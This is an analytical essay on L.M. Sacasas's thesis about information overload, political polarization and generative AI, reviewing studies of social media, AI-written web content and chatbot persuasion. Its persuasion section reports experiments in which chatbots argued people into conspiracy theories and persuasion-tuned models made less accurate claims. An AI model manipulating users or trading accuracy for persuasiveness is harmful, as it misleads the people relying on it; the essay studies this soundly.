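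His remark in *Narrative Collapse* that persuasion comes down to repetition fits them better, and some evidence now supports it. *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, a 2026 replication study, suggests that repeated exposure could be one way belief in a conspiracy theory grows, though the researchers did not test whether the effect lasts. Who repeats the claim also matters. After a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump in 2024, people who heard a conspiracy theory about the attack from someone they knew were more likely to believe it, according to *Information from social ties predicts conspiracy beliefs* (2025). The link may not be causal, since people choose their friends. Still, it fits the second step of the argument, because people who can't check a claim themselves have to rely on someone else.

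None of these studies measured whether the style has spread. A researcher could compare letters that citizens sent to politicians in the 1970s with messages they send now, and count how often the writers connect unrelated facts into a hidden pattern. If they did so no more often now, the title of Sacasas's essay would be wrong in the sense he intended.

### Who became more polarized

Researchers measure polarization in at least two ways. Affective polarization is how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward others. Issue polarization is how far apart the parties' supporters are on questions such as immigration. If group loyalty is a defense against too much information, both should grow fastest among people exposed to the most information.

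Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017), in *Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization*, combined eight measures of polarization into one index and compared age groups. On the index and on seven of the eight measures, polarization grew more among Americans over 65 than among those aged 18 to 39, who use the internet far more. Shapiro told Brown University (2017) that the comparison covered 1996 to 2016, and Boxell told The Brown Daily Herald (2017) that their index had been rising since 1972.

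Comparisons between age groups can mislead, because older people differ from younger ones in many ways. Experiments avoid this problem. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports what was then the largest experiment in which people gave up Facebook or Instagram. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, who each spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They paid a random 27% of them $150 each to stay off it for the six weeks before the election, and paid the others $25 each to stay off for one week. Researchers at Meta, which owns both platforms, took part, but the academics had the final say on the analysis and Meta could not block publication.

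Leaving Facebook reduced affective polarization by 0.031 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram reduced it by 0.030. Neither result was statistically significant, and Allcott and colleagues call the effects close to zero. They also cite an estimate that affective polarization in America has grown by about 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. Taken at face value, the Facebook estimate means that six weeks off the platform reversed about a year and a half of growth, a small effect but not obviously a trivial one. They found no significant effect on issue polarization and could rule out effects larger than 0.04 standard deviations.

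People who left Facebook became worse at recognizing real news events, but they also became less likely to believe three false claims, including that people had cast millions of fraudulent ballots. Their trust in other news sources did not change. Sacasas might have hoped that escaping the flood of information would restore some trust, but these people only partly escaped it, since they spent about eight more minutes a day on other social apps.

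A smaller experiment before the 2018 midterm elections had found a larger effect. A month without Facebook reduced issue polarization by 0.10 standard deviations. Gentzkow, who worked on both experiments, suggested to the Stanford research institute SIEPR that people hear so much about politics during a presidential election that Facebook makes little difference. Other studies also point to small effects. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports that removing political ads from people's feeds before the 2020 election had no detectable effect on polarization. *Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being, polarization, sense of belonging* links Twitter use to a rise of 0.03 standard deviations in affective polarization and 0.11 in sense of belonging. The rise in belonging is more relevant to Sacasas's view that people go online partly to find a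 group that will shelter them.

The newest evidence concerns people's ability to tell true from false rather than polarization. In *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, Li, Bond and colleagues (2026) asked two groups of Americans to judge true and false claims that had recently spread on social media, and tracked what 624 people in one group and 1,010 in the other did online. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, people averaged about 0.75. Someone who had given up on telling true from false would score near 0.5. Heavier users of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and Instagram scored no worse than lighter users. The data come from 2020 and 2021, and Li and colleagues warn that total time on a platform may not show what particular people saw there.

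However, *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (2022) found that most studies, including most of those designed to detect causes, linked digital media to more polarization. The disagreement is mainly about the size of the effect.

### What Sacasas could reply

Almost all of these studies compare people who live in the same country, but Sacasas is describing an environment that people remain in even after they close their accounts. A retired man who has never used Twitter still watches television hosts discuss what people post there, and he votes for politicians who campaign on it. Allcott and colleagues concede that switching Facebook off for everyone could have effects that their experiment cannot show. In a brief for the Cato Institute, the economists who compared age groups wrote that such indirect effects would have to be quite large relative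 to the direct ones for the internet to be the main cause of polarization.

The reply means that the best available experiments can't test the theory, so the remaining option is to compare whole societies. In *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* (2024), Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro used 149 surveys from twelve rich democracies over four decades. In 1978 the average American partisan rated their own party 27.4 points above the other on a 100-point scale, and by 2020 the gap was 56.3. This was the largest increase of any country in the main analysis. Polarization rose more slowly in five other countries and fell in six, including Japan, Sweden and Germany.

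After 2000, as the internet spread, polarization trended upward in ten of the twelve countries, which gives Sacasas's argument some support. But polarization grew faster where political elites moved further apart and where private 24-hour news channels multiplied, not where the share of people getting news online grew faster. Twelve countries are too few to establish what caused the rise.

Britain and Germany were the two exceptions after 2000, even though their people went online as people elsewhere did. To explain them, Sacasas would have to turn to differences between countries, such as their parties and broadcasters. He allows for these in principle, but the more they explain, the less the medium explains. His explanation of polarization would fail if better data showed that hostility between parties and trust in institutions followed such differences and had no relation to when a country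 went online.

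## What generative AI changes

Sacasas wrote his 2020 essays more than two years before the release of ChatGPT. He has since written often about AI, almost weekly in the summer of 2026. He now worries more about its effect on a person's judgment and attention than about shared stories. He does not mention narrative collapse in the essays discussed below, so any link to the 2020 argument is an inference.

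### AI as an environment

In *Your AI Is Not a Tool*, published on 22 June 2026, Sacasas objects to the common advice that AI is just a tool and people need only learn to use it well. He sees AI as an environment. People can't put it down as they would a tool, because it surrounds them, and it changes them while they are deciding how to use it. He thinks nearly two decades of smartphones and social media should have taught everyone this, because even vigilant users picked up the habits the products encouraged.

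Sacasas admits that his evidence is anecdotal. A reader at a company with 600,000 employees told him that the teams using AI most carefully were losing the ability to tell a good option from a merely safe one. A computer scientist described subtle shifts in his own judgment. Unlike much of what McLuhan said about perception, this claim would be fairly easy to test. An employer could ask careful and careless users to judge the same proposals without AI at the start and end of a year. If the careful users' judgment held up, Sacasas would be wrong that their care is "beside the point".

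He also doubts the popular safeguard of asking the chatbot to argue against the user. He quotes the writer Charley Johnson, who points out that people can defer to the chatbot's objection as easily as to its first answer.

Three weeks earlier, in *Do Not Resign From Life*, Sacasas had said that he found it difficult to comment on AI in general because it is not one thing. His caution applies here, because software that fills websites with text and a chatbot that answers questions could have opposite effects on shared stories, even though both may be part of the same environment.

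Sacasas has also been "playing with the idea" of AI as a denial-of-service attack on the human psyche. A denial-of-service attack sends a website so many requests that it cannot answer the genuine ones. He means the comparison to describe how others use AI on people more than how people use it themselves. In a footnote he adds that smartphones had already brought a "super-abundance of digital stimulation", and that AI merely makes those channels easier to weaponize. This is the closest he comes to his older idea of information superabundance, but stimulation is broader than information, since a stream of videos can exhaust people without making any claims for them to check.

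*AI Is Not Conscious, But It Is Becoming Our Unconscious*, from 16 June, has more to do with the Database. Sacasas starts from the media theorist Gregory Ulmer, who in the early 2000s called the internet a "prosthesis of our collective unconscious". Ulmer thought that people forget most of the images, texts and symbols that formed them, but that the internet keeps these within reach and links them by association, so people can examine them. Sacasas never expected much to come of this, and he thinks chatbots have the opposite effect. In his view, a chatbot puts a soothing conversation between people and the archive, and gives them "false clarity" when they might have learned more by staying uncertain for a while.

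In 2020, Sacasas compared using the internet to crossing the open sea. In a later essay, he describes a chatbot as lighting one clear path through a forest and hiding the rest. He introduces the essay as an odd piece about an intuition, and gives no example of a chatbot answer that concealed something a search would have found.

Sacasas also objects to what AI makes. *The Cat in the Tree* (2025), an essay in his newsletter, compares two experiences from one New Year's Eve. In the morning he came across a music video whose images, music and lyrics were all AI-generated. In the afternoon, out with his daughters, he saw a weathered cat that someone had put in a tree. *Feeding on Illusions*, from the summer of 2026, explains why he finds AI content so isolating. Someone who wonders what a painting means is asking a question of another person who lived in the same world, but an AI image has no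 such person behind it. He borrows a scene from a novel by Ursula Le Guin, in which a wizard can conjure supper but warns that people who eat illusions end up hungrier.

If Sacasas is right, AI can produce any number of small stories, but people should be reluctant to defer to them. His own example raises a doubt, because the person who posted the music video admired it and was surprised to learn that the music and lyrics were artificial too. The coldness may depend on knowing where a work came from, and if so, it won't protect people who don't know.

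### More to check and more to deny

One way to extend the 2020 argument is to apply it to synthetic material. If people already had more claims than they could check, AI adds more at almost no cost. And once everyone knows that a program can fake a photograph or a recording, anyone can dismiss a real one as fake. Each group would then find it easier to keep its own story, and fragmentation would deepen.

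Estimates of how much of the web AI has written vary widely:

- *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) draws on more than 5 million webpages from 2019 to 2026. Hardly any pages from before 2022 contained text written by AI, but by August 2026 almost a quarter did.
- Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI?* found significant signs of AI authorship in 9% of a sample of English-language sites in June 2026.
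- Price (2026), in *New Research*, reprints the summary of a study by Jonas Dolezal and colleagues, who classified roughly 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025.
- UTS (2026), the University of Technology Sydney, reports an estimate by the firm Graphite that AI wrote most of the text in about half of articles.

These figures conflict less than they seem to. Dolezal's team counted only new sites, while each of Pew's snapshots mixes new pages with ones that predate ChatGPT. If 1,000 human-written pages are already online and 200 more appear, 35% of them written by AI, then 70 of the 1,200 pages, or about 6%, are AI-written. The thresholds also differ, so a page with one AI-written paragraph would count as containing AI text but not as mostly AI text. UTS adds that many people now write with AI's help, which makes any division between human and machine text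 uncertain.

None of these numbers measures falsehood, and they are weak evidence of what people read. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* finds that AI text is most common, and has grown fastest, on the pages least central in the web's network of links, and is rarest on the most central ones. It is also much less common on government and university sites than on commercial ones. So most of the growth has been on pages that few links lead to. Social media could still put synthetic posts in front of millions, but that depends partly on the platforms. According to the Institute of Global Politics' *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (2026), platforms want users to post more but have to bear the cost of moderating those posts.

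People's denial of real evidence may matter more than the number of fakes, because a few famous fakes could be enough to make people suspicious of everything. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said that the threat to elections will pass once everyone gets used to fakes. Behavioral Scientist's *What Happens When AI-Generated Lies Are More Compelling than the Truth?* presents the opposite view, that the danger grows as people adjust, because they may go from treating everything as evidence to treating nothing that way. This resembles the "epistemic nihilism" that Sacasas feared in 2020.

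Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested something close to this in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, published in 2024. Participants learned of a politician's scandal, and some also read the politician's statement that the story was false. The denial won back some support when people had only read about the scandal, but it mostly failed when they had seen a video. The experiments predate today's AI video, so someone should repeat them. If denials now work against video as well, people have lost a kind of evidence that used to settle arguments.

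### One answer in place of many paths

In 2020, Sacasas argued that shared stories lost their authority because people online could see many other ways to connect the same facts. A chatbot connects the facts for them. It selects some material and returns a fluent account, much as a storyteller would. If millions of people ask about the same event and get the same account, they might start to agree again, or they might just repeat the same words because the same few companies supplied them.

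There is good evidence that generative AI is making text more uniform. Ghafouri argues in *A Theory of Information, Variation, and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that as people defer more to AI, its output pulls what they write and think toward the statistical average. Dolezal's team found such an effect on the web, where text was also becoming oddly cheerful, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*.

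Competition between AI companies may not produce much variety in their models' answers. In the 2025 paper *Artificial Hivemind*, Liwei Jiang and colleagues put open-ended questions to more than 70 language models and found that models from different developers often gave very similar answers. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, most answers were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver".

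But people who share a style can still reach different conclusions. A chatbot that flatters its users could tell a Republican and a Democrat different things in the same pleasant tone. Even identical answers would not give people the common starting point that broadcasting did. People who watched the evening news knew that their neighbors had watched it too, and could build on it in conversation the next day. Chatbot conversations are private, so users don't know what others were told.

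The two effects pull apart because synthetic posts increase the number of items people come across, while chatbots reduce the number of routes between items that people can see. Which one prevails probably depends on conditions like these, which are inferences and not findings:

| Condition | Favors fragmentation | Favors agreement or uniformity |
|---|---|---|
| Where people get news | Mostly from feeds, where fakes compete with real reports | Mostly by asking a chatbot |
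| How far answers vary | The chatbot adapts its conclusions to each user | Users of all parties get the same conclusions |
| Who supplies chatbots | Each political camp has its own | A few similar models serve nearly everyone |
| What people ask about | An event in the past hour | A question with a long public record |

Both could happen at once. Americans might come to agree on whether a vaccine is safe while they fight over clips from a riot. Whether the result counts as agreement depends on people being able to see an answer's sources, find out where experts disagree and challenge what they are told.

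### Persuasion and accuracy

Sacasas doubted that fact-checks would help people who had stopped trusting the fact-checkers. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published an experiment in *Science* that gave some reason to think otherwise. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. Some then discussed the theory for three rounds with GPT-4 Turbo, a long-outdated model, while others talked to the model about something unrelated. Among those who discussed their theory, belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims by the model true and one misleading.

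Unlike a published fact-check, the chatbot could reply to each person's own reasons, in as much detail as they wanted. Superabundance is less of a burden to someone who has help sorting it. In a 2025 follow-up, Esther Boissin and colleagues found that the conversations worked about as well when participants thought they were talking to a human expert, so the effect does not seem to depend on a special trust in machines. But the participants in these studies had agreed to talk, and someone who suspects that an AI company is part of the plot may never start the conversation.

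Later work showed that chatbots can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In 2026 Costello and colleagues had 2,724 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which argued either for the theory or against it. A version without its safety restrictions raised belief as effectively as it lowered it, and the standard version did nearly as well. Participants also liked the chatbot better when it argued for the conspiracy. Telling it to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting the theory, and a second, corrective conversation reversed the increase in belief. The developer's instructions therefore matter at least as much as the medium, which conflicts with McLuhan's view that content hardly matters.

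Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported the largest test of AI persuasion in December 2025. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked about politics with one or more of 19 models. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. The most persuasive models filled their answers with factual claims, and the methods that increased persuasion also tended to make those claims less accurate. This ought to worry Sacasas more than the number of AI-written websites, because someone talking to a chatbot that makes twenty claims in a minute faces the problem he described in 2020 within a single conversation.

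Ordinary chatbots also get the news wrong. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a study in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged about 3,000 answers from four assistants. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with sources, and major accuracy problems in 20%. Broadcasters have a stake in the result because chatbots compete with them for audiences. Companies have also replaced the tested models since then. Still, the study suggests that a person who relied on a single chatbot answer about the news in 2025 ran a substantial risk of being misinformed.

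AI could also ease divisions without conversing with users. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues built a browser extension that used a language model to find posts on X expressing hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules. For ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, they moved such posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 users. People who saw fewer of them felt about two points warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale, roughly the size of the change the researchers would expect over three years based on the American trend, while people who saw more felt colder. The team did not need X's permission, but a platform that wanted to keep people angry could use the same software.

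The optimistic case is that chatbot companies want customers from every party and lose business when their products are wrong, whereas a social media company can earn money from a quarrel. This argument is reasonable if users reward accuracy, but Costello's participants preferred the chatbot that misled them, so users may not always do so.

### Training perception

At the end of *Your AI Is Not a Tool*, Sacasas suggests that to deal with these problems, people need to train their perception "in an ascetical mode" more than they need media literacy. Asceticism usually means religious self-denial, such as fasting. Sacasas takes the idea from the late work of Ivan Illich, who came to believe that people had moved from an age of tools to an age of systems. In his view, people cannot separate themselves from a system as they can from a tool, and the system changes what they are able to notice.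 Illich therefore wanted a disciplined recovery of the senses, and he thought friendship depended on it.

The three questions Sacasas gave students in 2016 do not fully address this problem. "Who wrote this?" has no simple answer when a model generated the text. Asking whether one wants a claim to be true still helps, but it relies on reasoning, and he now thinks the damage happens before reasoning begins.

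He says little about what the training would involve day to day, but his other work gives some idea. In the Connective Tissue interview, he told Sam Pressler that when a child draws the living room, no parent should reply that an image generator could have done it better, because the child enjoys drawing and becomes more skilled at it. *Do Not Resign From Life* makes the same case for adults, who should keep thinking and writing for the joy of it, just as a kite (the bird) has no reason to stop flying because airplanes are faster.

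This advice, though attractive, does not address the problem he described in 2020. A person with well-trained senses may notice more about a street, a friend or a poem, but still can't see for themselves whether officials in another state counted the votes correctly. They have to trust somebody, as Sacasas argued, and trust on that scale needs institutions. Tech Policy Press' *In Post-Authenticity AI Age, Knowledge Institutions Matter More Than Ever* makes a similar point about technical fixes such as certificates that a video is authentic, which mean nothing to people who distrust whoever issued them.

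Some of his readers have raised the objection too. A former student of the philosopher Albert Borgmann commented on the essay about the unconscious that people have limited willpower, so they should use their calmer moments to shape surroundings that make good choices easy. Private companies now shape those surroundings without asking anyone. Sacasas partly concedes the point in another footnote, where he writes that machines wear down the vigilance they require, and that being able to do something once doesn't mean being able to do it always. He could answer that a habit takes less effort than vigilance, which is true once someone has the habit. But he has also said that an environment forms even its most virtuous users, and he doesn't explain why those who practice asceticism would be an exception.

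In the interview with Pressler, Sacasas says he has made peace with the thought that it may not be his job to supply the answers. He says a household can do only a little and a small community can do more, and he admires the Amish for deciding together which technologies to adopt. But he admits that most people have no community with that kind of authority.

Sacasas may not want to rebuild the old institutions. Following the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, he calls AI a conservative technology because it props up bureaucratic systems that might otherwise collapse and leave people free to imagine better ones. He does not say which systems he means. If they include courts and election offices, people would still need a way to settle disputed vote counts until they had replacements.
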